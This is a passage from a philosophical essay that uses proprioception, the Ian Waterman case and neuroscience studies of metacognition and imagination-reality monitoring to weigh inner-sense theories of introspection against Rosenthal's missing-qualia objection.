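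Armstrong also argues that some perception must happen without an organ of this kind. To move a sense organ deliberately, a person has to perceive what is happening to it. If she always needed another movable organ for that, she would need a third to control the second, and so on without end. He thinks the series in fact stops with bodily perception, and that introspection similarly involves nothing that one is aware *with*.

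The argument has a gap, because the feedback could come through the organ that is moving. A man who turns his head to hear a speaker better can tell from the sound that he has turned far enough. The regress therefore does not prove that perception without a movable organ must exist. Armstrong does not need the proof, since proprioception is an example of such perception, if it is perception.

The University of Notre Dame guide to Shoemaker's first lecture also compares proprioception with introspection, which lacks an organ. If people perceive the position of their limbs without an organ they can control, then perception typically involves such an organ but doesn't always. Shoemaker can accept this, since his list of features describes only a stereotype of perception.

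### Ian Waterman

The best evidence of what proprioception does comes from people who have lost it. In 1971 Ian Waterman, a nineteen-year-old butcher in Jersey, fell ill with an infection, and his immune system apparently destroyed the large sensory nerve fibres below his neck. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that drive his muscles still worked. But he had lost his sense of touch, and he did not know where his limbs were unless he looked at them. At first he could not sit up. He taught himself to move again by watching his body and planning each movement. Learning to walk took more than a year, and he fell if the lights went out.

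People with this condition can control their movements as long as they can see them, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that feeling one's movements does not seem necessary for action. But Waterman's difficulties show how much proprioception ordinarily contributes. It makes the position of every limb available at once, even in the dark and while the person is thinking about something else. Some of his difficulties probably came from losing his sense of touch at the same time.

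Healthy people seldom notice such information. Eric Schwitzgebel gave participants a device that beeped at random and asked them whether they had been feeling anything in their left foot just before the beep. Their answers varied widely, and one participant reported a feeling only 16 per cent of the time. Defenders of inner sense can use such evidence against the claim that people would surely notice an extra sense if they had one.

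### Gallagher's case against perception

Shaun Gallagher argues in *Bodily self-awareness and object perception* (2003) that proprioceptive awareness is primarily non-perceptual. He wants to defend a feature of bodily self-knowledge called immunity to error through misidentification. Suppose several people are sitting round a small table. A woman who looks down and sees crossed legs may take her neighbour's legs for her own. If instead she feels that her legs are crossed, she may be wrong about their position, but it makes no sense for her to wonder whose legs they are. Gallagher thinks that if proprioception were perception, she could also be wrong about whose legs she feels.

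However, sight sometimes gives the same immunity. The British philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that someone who sees a tree in front of him cannot wonder, "someone is standing in front of a tree, but is it I?" He can see that he is in front of the tree without having to identify himself. If vision can support judgements of this kind and still be perception, so can proprioception.

In *Bodily Self-Knowledge as a Special Form of Perception*, Tang (2022) reports a different argument from Gallagher, that proprioception has no privileged point from which it presents the body. People see things from where their eyes are, so one tree looks nearer than another, but nobody feels her knee as nearer than her foot in this way. Gallagher later argued in *Why a Perceptual Zero-Point Amounts to Nothing*, however, that the supposed bodily origin of perception is a complete abstraction that misleads the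 study of perception and action. If he is right, the lack of such a point hardly distinguishes proprioception from sight.

Both arguments draw on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that the body as we live in it anchors our perspective on other things and so cannot be one more object we perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a person may perceive her body as the subject of her experience, without treating it as just another object.

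Ellen Fridland, who replied to Gallagher in 2011, thinks he misunderstands the difference between proprioceptive information, which the nervous system uses all the time, and proprioceptive awareness. People pay little attention to their limbs in ordinary action, but this fact about awareness does not show what kind of process supplies the information. In blindsight, too, some mechanism picks out a stimulus that the person is not aware of seeing.

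The rubber hand illusion supports her distinction. Participants who say they feel their hand in the wrong place can still reach accurately for its real location with the other hand. The information that guides their reach is more accurate than their awareness of where the hand is.

Fridland also argues that treating proprioception as perception helps explain how it interacts with the other senses and how people improve it with practice. This seems right about the interaction. Vision and proprioception both provide estimates of where the hand is, and the brain combines them, which would be harder to understand if only one of them were a form of perception. But the interaction doesn't prove that proprioception is perception, since expectations can also affect what people see without being perceptions.

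### One body or many parts

Another argument against counting proprioception as perception starts from a requirement that Shoemaker proposed in 1986. Ordinary senses present many objects, he wrote, and a perceiver can single one out from the rest. José Luis Bermúdez calls this the multiple-objects constraint. Evans and M. G. F. Martin add that each person can be aware of only one object "from the inside", her own body. It follows that bodily awareness is not perception. Martin does not draw this conclusion, because he rejects the constraint. He thinks that people perceive their bodies as bounded things within a larger space.

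Armstrong challenged the claim that proprioception has only one object. He imagined one person feeling the movements of another's limbs through some connection, perhaps a kind of wave. Evans's defenders answer that such a connection would be a new sense, not ordinary proprioception with a wider range.

Schwenkler describes a more ordinary case in *The Objects of Bodily Awareness*. Jack feels what seems to be his index finger moving, looks down, and finds that it was his thumb. He had no doubt that the finger was his own, but he picked out the wrong one. Schwenkler concludes that a person's bodily awareness has many objects, the parts of her body, and that it meets the constraint.

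One could save the single-object view by treating the awareness of each body part as a separate sense, but nobody has an independent reason to do that. Martin gives a better defense, arguing that people always feel their body parts as parts of one body, so the whole body is the principal object. Schwenkler replies that feeling an elbow as *my* elbow does not make the elbow a less important object of awareness. He adds that people describe what they feel by mentioning their hands, feet and shoulders, and rarely the body as a whole. It still isn't obvious that body parts are separate objects in the sense Shoemaker intended. A critic could say that Jack perceived one object, his body, and was wrong about where in it the movement was.

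Schwenkler's argument is less helpful to inner sense than it may seem. He thinks introspection fails the test that proprioception passes, since nobody wonders which part of her mind she is introspecting. Armstrong could answer that the objects of inner sense are mental states, not parts of the mind, and that a person has many such states. A man who takes his fear for anger is wrong about one of them. But he seems to have got its kind wrong rather than confused it with another state he is in, the way Jack confused his finger with his thumb.

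Howe (2019), in *Having a Body and Having a Perspective*, reads Armstrong and Schwenkler as both trying to show that the body exists independently of our awareness of it, and that this awareness merely detects what is already the case. Howe disagrees, holding that bodily awareness is partly what makes a body one's own, just as Shoemaker thinks that being aware of one's beliefs is part of having them. If she is right, proprioception is self-awareness without perception and cannot serve as a model for inner sense. Waterman's case is a difficulty for this view, because his legs were still his, and still crossed or uncrossed, after he stopped feeling them. Howe can reply that he lost some of his unity as an agent. That may well be true, but it does not make the position of his legs depend on anyone's awareness.

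### Anscombe on knowledge without observation

Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people normally know the position of their limbs without observing it. Someone who says that his legs are crossed has not worked this out from a sensation, because "nothing shews him the position of his limbs" (Anscombe 1957). She accepts that people talk of "the sensation of crossed legs", but they can describe this supposed sensation only by mentioning the crossed legs. She thinks that a sensation can be a basis for knowledge only if people can describe it in some other way.

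Tang uses two mistakes to show how proprioception differs from sight. A tourist on a boat shouts that she sees a crocodile, and the guide tells her that it is a log. She can then describe what she saw more modestly, as something brown and elongated. A man recovering from anaesthesia in his lower body says, without looking, that his legs are bent, and then sees that they are straight. When asked why he thought they were bent, he can only say that it felt that way.

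The vibration illusion is an obvious objection, since the person feels her arm move while knowing that it is still. How things appear to her seems to differ from what she believes, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. Anscombe anticipated such examples and was not persuaded that they reveal a separately describable sensation. Tang thinks she overlooked the possibility that the sensations have spatial content, such as *my arm is straight*, but no quality comparable to blue. He concludes that proprioception is a special kind of perception.

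Waterman's case bears on a different part of Anscombe's view. He could still move his limbs but could not tell where they were without looking, so ordinary knowledge of limb position depends on signals from the limbs. Anscombe can accept this, because her claim that people do not use a sensation as evidence is compatible with their needing healthy nerves. Even so, the dependence makes proprioception look more like a sense than her phrase "without observation" suggests, because a system that stops working when its input is cut is gathering information, whether or not the person notices how.

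John McDowell goes further than Anscombe and denies that people normally have proprioceptive sensations at all, though he thinks they are susceptible to having them. Brian O'Shaughnessy holds that the sensations are always there but so recessive that people hardly ever attend to them. Introspection will probably not settle this, because checking whether one's arm feels like anything means attending to it, and attention may produce the feeling.

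### How far the comparison supports inner sense

Proprioception largely answers the objection that inner sense has no organ people can control. The arguments that proprioception is not perception are weak, and if it is perception, then a sense can work through thousands of scattered receptors that nobody can direct at will. Critics therefore cannot reject inner sense on the ground that people have nothing like an eye to direct at their beliefs.

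But all three bodily senses have receptors. A muscle spindle converts stretch into a nerve signal, just as the eye converts light. These senses therefore give little support to the reply that inner sense needs no such conversion because its objects are already events in the brain. The best physiological precedent for that reply is the way the brain takes account of its own motor commands when it works out where a limb is. It needs no receptor to obtain those commands, but the rest of proprioception depends on receptors, so the precedent does not show that a whole sense could do without them.

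Sensory qualities are a harder problem for higher-order perception theories. The qualities of proprioception and balance can be so faint that people miss them for years, which weakens any argument based on brief introspection. But they become noticeable under the right conditions, as when vibrating a tendon makes an arm feel as if it is moving, or spinning in a chair causes dizziness. Nobody has described comparable conditions in which awareness of one's own seeing takes on a quality distinct from the colours seen.

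Armstrong's *Introspection* also compares introspection to feeling pressure on the skin. A person may be aware only that *something* is pressing with more or less force, and Armstrong thinks introspection gives similarly abstract information about mental states. The example shows how little a perception can reveal about its object, but pressure feels like something, so it is a poor example of perception without qualities.

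McDowell denies that people normally feel the position of their limbs, but he also denies that they perceive it, partly because of his doubts about the sensations. A theorist who uses his first claim to argue that perception can lack qualities altogether must therefore explain why proprioception still counts as perception. This is close to the problem that the missing-qualia objection raises for inner sense.

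Further evidence for proprioception is that Waterman lost it while his intelligence, eyesight and muscles remained intact. Inner sense lacks this kind of evidence. On Armstrong's theory, someone who lost inner sense in the same way would be permanently like the absent-minded driver. Blindsight is the nearest known case, but a person with blindsight may have lost much of her sight and not just her awareness of it.

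## Evidence for monitoring mechanisms in the brain

Ian Waterman lost his proprioception to an illness that left his muscles and eyesight working. If inner sense is a functional organ, some injury or experiment should likewise be able to disrupt it without destroying sight. Neuroscientists have looked for roughly this kind of mechanism, often for other reasons. Most of them study metacognition, the monitoring and assessment of one's own mental processes. They ask, for example, how people can tell that they have misjudged what they saw.

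### What an organ of inner sense would have to do

An organ of inner sense would have to take first-order states as its input, so a mechanism that inferred what a person perceives from her behaviour would not count. People may rely partly on their own behaviour when they judge how sure they are, for example on how quickly they responded. Someone who relied only on such cues would be like Shoemaker's George, who learns about his own mind from evidence that any observer has.

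The organ would also have to represent its input as a state of the subject. Suppose a woman looking into fog thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a cow. Her estimate is about the shape, so it is first-order. If she registers that she is seeing the shape badly, she represents her own seeing, which is higher-order. Experimenters can easily confuse the two, because either could lead her to give the same confidence rating.

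The best evidence for a monitoring organ would be a case where it failed while first-order perception survived. An organ that never failed on its own might still exist, but researchers would have trouble distinguishing it from part of the visual system.

### How experimenters measure metacognition

In a typical experiment, a participant decides which of two circles contains more dots and then rates her confidence. Her ratings alone are a poor measure of metacognition, because a bold person gives high ratings whether she is right or wrong. Anyone who sees the dots well will also find it easier to tell her correct answers from her wrong ones. Researchers deal with both problems using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence.

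The theory measures how well a person tells two stimuli apart with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"). Let *H* be the proportion of trials with more dots on the left on which she answers "left", and *F* the proportion of trials with more dots on the right on which she wrongly answers "left". Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If *H* is 84 per cent and *F* is 16 per cent, *d′* is about 1 − (−1), or 2.

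A second number, meta-*d′*, measures how well her confidence separates her correct answers from her errors. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer, whose confidence made full use of the evidence, would need to produce her pattern of confidence ratings.

For example, suppose Anna and Ben each do 100 trials and get 84 right, with a *d′* of 2. Each is confident about 50 correct answers, but Anna is also confident about 2 of her 16 errors and Ben about 6 of his. Anna's confidence ratings separate her correct answers from her errors about as well as those of an ideal observer with a *d′* of 2, so her meta-*d′* is about 2 and her ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is about 1. Ben's ratings are about as good as those of an ideal observer with a *d′* of 1, so his ratio is about 0.5. He sees the dots as well as Anna does but is worse at noticing his errors.

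### Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues linked the ability to judge one's own performance to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Healthy people with more grey matter there tended to have confidence that better matched their performance on a visual task. How well the two matched was also correlated with the condition of the connecting white matter. These correlations do not establish that the region does the monitoring.

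Brain damage provides a stronger test. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, eleven with damage to the temporal lobe, and nineteen healthy people. All the patients had had surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier. Each participant did 200 trials of the dot task, with the dots shown for 0.7 seconds, and 200 trials of a memory task, in which they chose which of two words had been on a list of fifty. After every answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

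| Group | Dot judgements correct | Meta-*d′*/*d′*, dots | Meta-*d′*/*d′*, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage (7) | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No brain damage (19) | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The computer adjusted the difficulty of the dot task to keep everyone's accuracy about the same, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that the two groups saw the dots equally well. Better evidence is that the prefrontal patients needed an average difference of 3.7 dots, close to the healthy group's 3.5. The patients were also no less confident overall, but when they judged dots, and only then, their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

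These patients had impaired monitoring but intact perception, which is close to what a defender of inner sense would hope to find. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only seven patients, their damage extended into other parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the difference between them and the temporal lobe patients was of borderline statistical significance. Judging one's own perception might also be harder than judging one's memory, in which case damage to a single monitor could affect the harder task first. Fleming and colleagues think this less likely because the two tasks required similar confidence judgements.

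### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses

Researchers can also disrupt part of a healthy brain for a few minutes with magnetic pulses. Rounis and colleagues did this in 2010 to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies next to the anterior region. Their twenty participants briefly saw a square and a diamond, followed by another pattern that made the shapes harder to see. Participants reported which shape was on which side and whether their view was relatively clear or unclear. The experimenters adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75 per cent. After 20 seconds of pulses to each side of the brain, participants' meta-*d′* fell relative to their *d′* by about 0.4 more than after sham stimulation.

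In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce the result. They replaced the sham with real pulses to the top of the head, because pulses to the prefrontal cortex often make the face twitch and participants might notice the difference. They also asked about confidence instead of clarity. Their first experiment began with 90 volunteers in five groups, and 53 of the volunteers had usable data. The difference between meta-*d′* and *d′* changed by only 0.06 more in the prefrontal group than in the control group, and in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

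Their second experiment tested each person more than once. Of seventeen participants with usable data, three showed the expected drop after prefrontal stimulation and four showed a clear improvement. None had both a drop after prefrontal stimulation and no change after control stimulation. Together, the two experiments gave a Bayes factor of 0.34, very close to the usual threshold for substantial evidence of no effect.

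Bor and colleagues suspect that the original result came from unreliable data. When someone gives nearly the same rating on every trial, the proportions approach 0 or 1, *z* approaches infinity, and small chance variations can make meta-*d′* very large or small. By their criteria, 13 of the 20 original participants had such data. When Bor and colleagues put similar participants back into their own first experiment, they also found a significant difference, but it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group.

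This criticism is convincing, but the new experiments do not rule out a prefrontal monitor. Bor and colleagues suggest that pulses at safe strengths may be too weak to disturb metacognition, or that the brain may adapt to them within seconds. In *Response to Ruby et al*, they add that they never denied the other evidence for a prefrontal role, including lesion studies.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, researchers used brain scans to locate the lateral prefrontal cortex and a control site, then stimulated both in the same participants. The participants then judged the orientation or emotion of faces shown for less than 20 milliseconds. This time the researchers concluded that the prefrontal cortex does support metacognition. Two years later, Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022) still described the stimulation evidence as inconsistent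 when they proposed two further experiments in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*. For now, the lesion study is better evidence than any of the stimulation studies, even though it had only seven patients.

### Telling perception from imagination

Besides confidence, a monitor could assess whether a visual state comes from the eyes or from the imagination. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain needs to distinguish the two. Someone buying a couch may imagine turning it to see whether it will fit through her front door. A separate system for imagination would have to duplicate everything her visual system has learned about how objects look and move. Using the visual system for both seeing and imagining is more efficient, but then she needs some way to avoid believing that the couch is already indoors.

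This suggests an answer to Carruthers's complaint that no known benefit would explain why inner sense evolved. An animal that mistook an imagined tiger for a real one would waste energy running away, and the opposite mistake could kill it. Sorting visual states by their source would help any creature that can imagine, and it does not obviously require thoughts about the mind.

The brain seems to reuse its visual system for mental imagery. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, describe a study by Wadia and colleagues, who recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients with electrodes already in their brains. The patients looked at objects and later imagined them. In the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, about 40 per cent of the neurons tuned to objects became active again during imagery, encoding the objects in a similar way.

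If perceiving and imagining produce such similar brain activity, people should sometimes confuse them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this with only one trial per participant, because people quickly learn that some of the stimuli are real. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge whether something is real by how strong the combined signal is.

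Dijkstra and other colleagues looked for the mechanism in a 2025 brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. Participants in the scanner imagined stripes sloping left or right while they watched a screen of visual noise. On half the trials the screen also contained faint stripes, and participants had to say whether any were there. They were more likely to report stripes that matched the ones they were imagining, even when the screen contained only noise.

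Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of what participants saw and what they imagined, and it predicted these mistakes from trial to trial. A frontal network that included the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, tracked their yes-or-no answers. In the researchers' interpretation, described in Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the fusiform gyrus produces a "reality signal" and the anterior insula compares it with a threshold. Perception usually produces a stronger signal than imagery, so the system works most of the time. If the threshold were too low, a person might mistake her own imagery for something real, which could explain some hallucinations.

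On this interpretation, part of the brain takes first-order visual activity as its input and evaluates it. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, similarly read the results as evidence that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. But brain scans only show which activity correlates with which answer. Dijkstra told *Scientific American* that her group still has to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real, which is technically very difficult.

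The anterior insula's role is also uncertain. In *When fakes feel real*, people judged how real faces looked in images, some of which were computer-generated. The anterior insula was less active for faces that seemed more real. The task was very different, since nobody had to distinguish seeing from imagining, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating the region as a detector of reality.

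In data from Wadia and colleagues (2026), a computer program could tell seen objects from imagined ones using only a small number of neurons in the ventral temporal cortex. The visual system therefore already contains the information needed to tell them apart. A separate monitor might read this information, or the visual system might use it without one.

Northwestern University's *imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes a brain-imaging study in which imagining rich scenes or inner speech overlapped most with perception at later stages of processing, after the brain has interpreted what the senses supply. Only eight people took part, but they provided more than 60 hours of scans. If early sensory areas are less active in imagination, the brain could use their activity as a sign that something is real. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea doubt that any one sign would be enough, because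 imagery can be rich in sensory detail and, although people usually control what they imagine, some images arise involuntarily. They think the brain probably weighs several signs, possibly in prefrontal circuits for metacognition.

In a conference poster, *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) looked for brain regions that distinguish seeing from imagining, regardless of the object. They reanalysed two public sets of brain scans and found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. Their candidates do not include the fusiform gyrus or the anterior insula. This is not a contradiction, because the methods differ, but researchers have not yet agreed on where the monitor would be.

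### One monitor or several

The evidence mostly favours several specialised monitoring mechanisms, whereas Armstrong's description of the brain scanning itself suggests a single faculty that covers perceptions, memories, beliefs and emotions. The prefrontal patients in the 2014 study monitored their memories as well as healthy people did. An earlier study of healthy people also linked accurate confidence about vision to more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, and accurate confidence about memory to more grey matter in the medial parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain.

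The brain regions involved may also depend on whether people judge their performance before or after a task. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, link the lateral prefrontal cortex to judgements of how well one has just done, and suggest that predictions of how well one will do may depend on the medial prefrontal cortex. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Judgments of Learning*, connect predictions of whether one will remember something later with the size of the left mid-insula. *Thinking about thinking*, which pooled many brain-imaging studies, also found that different kinds of metacognition involve different regions.

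Monkeys appear to have specialised monitors too. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reports that damage to the superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' monitoring of their own memories, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did not. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which monkeys bet on whether their answers were right. Temporarily switching off a dorsal prefrontal area made the monkeys worse at judging their memory of things they had seen, and switching off an anterior area affected their awareness of what they did not know. Monkeys can't describe their minds in words, so these results support Armstrong's view that monitoring does not require language. The results do not show that the monkeys represent their memories *as* memories, since a monkey could learn to bet low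 whenever a certain signal was weak.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring mechanisms share a component. People whose confidence is accurate on one task often have accurate confidence on others, and activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex is correlated with confidence in both perception and memory. Perhaps the most likely arrangement is a set of specialised monitors that feed into a common system for deciding and reporting.

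Inner sense could involve several monitors, just as perception of the world involves eyes, ears and skin, but this makes the theory's predictions more specific. If a separate monitor makes visual states conscious, damage to it should leave a person with unconscious vision but conscious memories. None of the prefrontal patients seems to have had this combination.

The results also weaken the argument from schizophrenia, which Nichols and Stich cite as possible evidence that a mechanism for detecting one's own mental states can break down. According to the review *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, one study linked differences in patients' metacognition to reduced activity in frontal and parietal regions. Another found that people with psychosis had poorer perceptual metacognition, but that this was unrelated to their loss of prefrontal grey matter. With several monitors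 in different places, it is hard to know which one an illness as varied as schizophrenia would have damaged.

### Whether metacognition is the awareness that makes states conscious

Rosenthal has a more basic objection to using this research as evidence for inner sense, which is that he thinks metacognition is not the awareness that makes a state conscious. In giving a confidence rating, a person assesses how likely her answer is to be right, whereas the awareness principle requires only that she be aware of the state she is in. Each seems able to occur without the other. A man with a name on the tip of his tongue is sure that he knows it, although his memory of the name is not conscious. Someone can also consciously see a red wall without assessing how well she sees it.

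The lesion study fits this objection. Patients whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy did not report that the dots had disappeared, and their average confidence was normal. Fleming and colleagues say they did not design the study to investigate conscious access, and they expect visibility and confidence to be separable. They mention an earlier study in which patients with prefrontal damage were less likely to report seeing briefly shown stimuli. That result is closer to a failure of awareness, but it could also be a failure of first-order vision.

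Prefrontal activity might have more to do with reporting experiences than with having them. Bor and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed a different image to each of a person's eyes, so the image she was aware of kept switching. Her prefrontal cortex was active when she pressed a button to report each switch, but much less active when the researchers tracked the switches from her eye movements instead.

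The best reply to Rosenthal is that confidence may be only one use of information that also makes states conscious. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) compares three recent theories of this kind. On Fleming's higher-order state space theory, a monitor assesses the strength of a first-order state, and the person becomes aware of the state's content if that strength passes a threshold. On Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, the monitor also estimates whether the state reflects the world, imagination or noise in the brain. Richard Brown's theory requires more, because the higher-order state must represent the first-order state's content again, perhaps in a different format. If either of the first two theories is right, poor confidence is a side effect of a fault in the monitor that makes states conscious, and a mild fault might impair a person's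 confidence without making her unaware of anything.

Work on imagination partly supports this reply, because it concerns how things seem to a person and not only how sure she is. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming, but the dream still looks real to her. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) found that when people mistook imagery for perception, their confidence ratings did not separate the two. The mechanism that makes something seem real may therefore differ from the one that produces confidence.

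But the same work raises a difficulty for the theory, which needs a mechanism that separates conscious states from unconscious ones. Imagining an apple is usually conscious, so a mechanism that distinguishes imagining an apple from seeing one usually separates two kinds of conscious state. Lau can answer that his monitor also detects noise and keeps it out of consciousness. The experiment with the stripes does not test this part of his theory, because the participants deliberately imagined something on every trial.

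### The premise that no organ exists

The missing-organ objection depends on the premise that no organ has mental states as its objects. On the functional reading, that premise now looks doubtful, because the brain very probably has mechanisms that gather information about its own perceptual states. At least one kind of monitoring can also fail in people who still see normally. Rosenthal's inference from missing sensory qualities to a missing organ has to be weighed against this more direct evidence.

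It is less clear that these mechanisms represent perceptual states as states of the subject. Someone who rates her confidence in a dot judgement may be estimating the dots rather than her own perception of them, and a participant who reports stripes is answering a question about the screen. A threshold on visual activity could produce both answers without anything in the brain having the content *I am seeing this badly* or *I am imagining this*. Such a threshold would be even further from providing the fine-grained content *seems red*, which the popular version of inner-sense theory requires. Of the three theories, Brown's has requirements closest to that version's, and the Ekhlasi poster is an early step in a collaboration meant to test Brown's theory against the other two.

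A critic can therefore accept that these monitors exist and narrow the premise to the claim that no organ makes mental states conscious by representing them. The data do not refute that claim, but they give it little support because few experiments have tried to disrupt a monitor and then asked people what they were aware of.

People with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, may provide a better test. Fleming and Dijkstra note that when these people try to imagine something, they can show activity in similar brain areas to other people, and that they can do memory tasks that seem to need visual images. One explanation is that the images are there but regions such as the prefrontal cortex fail to access them. Aphantasia would then be a loss of inner sense for imagery. However, a recent study found subtle differences in the visual representations themselves, so the problem may be in the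 first-order states rather than in a monitor.

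## Whether perceiving one's own states requires sensory qualities

Rosenthal could accept all of this brain research and still reject inner sense because of the missing-qualia objection, which no discovery about anatomy would answer. Even if the prefrontal cortex contains a monitor that takes perceptual states as its input, he can say that the monitor produces thoughts about those states, not perceptions of them, because perceptions have sensory qualities and the monitor's output has none.

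When a woman consciously sees a red wall, her seeing has a reddish quality. She is also aware of seeing the wall. If that awareness is itself a perception, it should have a quality of its own, but she seems to find only the reddish quality of her seeing.

### Rosenthal's argument

Rosenthal has argued in this way since 1990. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) give a recent version in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, which comes to this:

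1. Perceiving always involves sensory qualities, such as mental colours, tastes and smells.
2. Awareness of one's own conscious states involves no sensory qualities beyond those of the states themselves.

It follows that awareness of one's conscious states is not a form of perception. Weisberg and Rosenthal support the second premise by saying that nobody has a compelling independent reason to posit higher-order qualities. They conclude that this awareness is more like thought.

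An inner-sense theorist might claim only that the awareness resembles perception. According to Giustina and Kriegel, Rosenthal answered in 1990 that without sensory qualities any such analogy would be "idle". He seems to mean that the comparison would explain nothing. A theorist who says that awareness of one's seeing is like seeing, but without the qualities that distinguish seeing from thinking, has said little more than that it is awareness. Rosenthal (2026) similarly writes in the MIT Press *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* that the perceptual model may seem "little more than a metaphor", though there he mentions only the lack of a sense modality.

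Weisberg and Rosenthal have another reason for preferring thoughts. A woman with a conscious headache is aware of it as her own, and a sensory quality cannot represent a state as belonging to her. Some other kind of representation must do that, so they think higher-order qualities would be superfluous. But ordinary perception also combines qualities with other representations. Rosenthal holds that seeing a dog as a dog takes both visual qualities and the concept of a dog. Inner perception might similarly combine qualities with a concept of oneself, so the need for that concept shows only that qualities would not be enough by themselves.

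### Copies or new qualities

The inner-sense theorist could instead claim that awareness of one's own states does have sensory qualities, which people have overlooked. A critic can then ask whether these higher-order qualities differ from the first-order ones.

Suppose the sensory qualities of an inner perception are copies of those in the perception it represents. When a woman sees a red wall, her seeing has a reddish quality, and her inner perception of the seeing has another just like it. She could not tell the pair from a single quality, so nothing in her experience gives her a reason to believe in the copy. The copy also seems to serve no purpose. Carruthers has asked why a higher-order state should represent all the detail of a perception again when the perception already contains it.

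His question is also a problem for higher-order thought theories. On any higher-order theory, a person is aware of her state because something else represents it, so some repetition is unavoidable. A copied quality could therefore serve a purpose by representing the first-order quality. But if a thought can represent that quality equally well without having any quality of its own, the copy is no reason to prefer inner sense to higher-order thought.

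If the higher-order qualities differ from the first-order ones, consciously seeing a red wall should involve a second quality besides the reddish one, perhaps as unlike red as a smell is. Nobody reports such a quality. Shoemaker makes the same point when he remarks that nobody thinks a headache comes with a second sensation of the headache.

Shoemaker's denial is broader than Rosenthal's because it rules out any further appearance of the sensation, even one with no quality comparable to red. Some philosophers think proprioception produces appearances with no such quality, in which an arm simply seems straight. An inner sense that worked this way would satisfy Rosenthal's second premise but still conflict with Shoemaker's remark.

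The University of Notre Dame guide tentatively suggests an argument for the remark, based on a footnote of Shoemaker's. On this argument, appearances depend on a point of view, as when a coin looks round from the front and elliptical from the side. A mental state has no sides from which a person could inspect it, so it has no appearances. The guide leaves open whether someone could have different perspectives on a pain. A man can attend first to how sharp his toothache is and then to how unpleasant it is, but he seems to be noticing two features of the pain, not one feature from two angles. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that appearances depend on a point of view in all perception, since the smell of coffee can be stronger or fainter but hardly has a front and a side.

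Without a better argument, Shoemaker's remark depends on what people find when they introspect. That is some evidence, but people can miss the faint qualities of bodily senses for years. The critic also has to say what a sensory quality is, and Rosenthal's answer complicates his own case against inner sense.

### Qualities as a means of discrimination

Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, defend the premise that perceiving always involves sensory qualities, which they call mental qualities. They distinguish perceiving low-level properties, such as colours, sounds and shapes, from perceiving high-level ones, such as being a dog or a moving train. In their view, mental qualities alone are enough for perceiving a colour. Perceiving a dog as a dog also requires a concept, and can involve any of many different combinations of qualities. They hold that both count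 as perceiving because of the role mental qualities play.

Berger and Rosenthal define mental qualities by what they enable people to discriminate. To tell a shade of red from its neighbours, a person must be in a different mental state for each shade, and mental qualities are the properties in which those states differ. The colours a person can discriminate form a space with dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, and the person's mental colours form a corresponding space. Each mental colour represents the colour in the matching position, and does so accurately when an instance of that colour produces it.

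This makes the premise nearly true by definition, since Berger and Rosenthal also hold that all perceiving consists in discriminating. But the same definition makes it harder to deny that inner sense has qualities. A monitor in the brain that was in one state when its owner saw red and in another when she saw orange would discriminate her experiences. By Berger and Rosenthal's reasoning about colours, the monitor's states must differ in some property, and that property looks very like a higher-order quality. An inner sense would then have qualities simply because it discriminates experiences.

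Rosenthal can answer that thoughts differ too. The thought that one is seeing red contains a different concept from the thought that one is seeing orange, and no quality is involved. This is fair, but it leaves open whether the monitor's states differ in their concepts or in their qualities. To settle this by definition, he would have to say that mental qualities discriminate only perceptible things, and that mental states are not perceptible. He does hold this. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, quotes a passage from 2000 in which Rosenthal says that we do not become aware of mental qualities by perceiving them. An inner-sense theorist denies that claim, so Rosenthal cannot use it as a premise against her.

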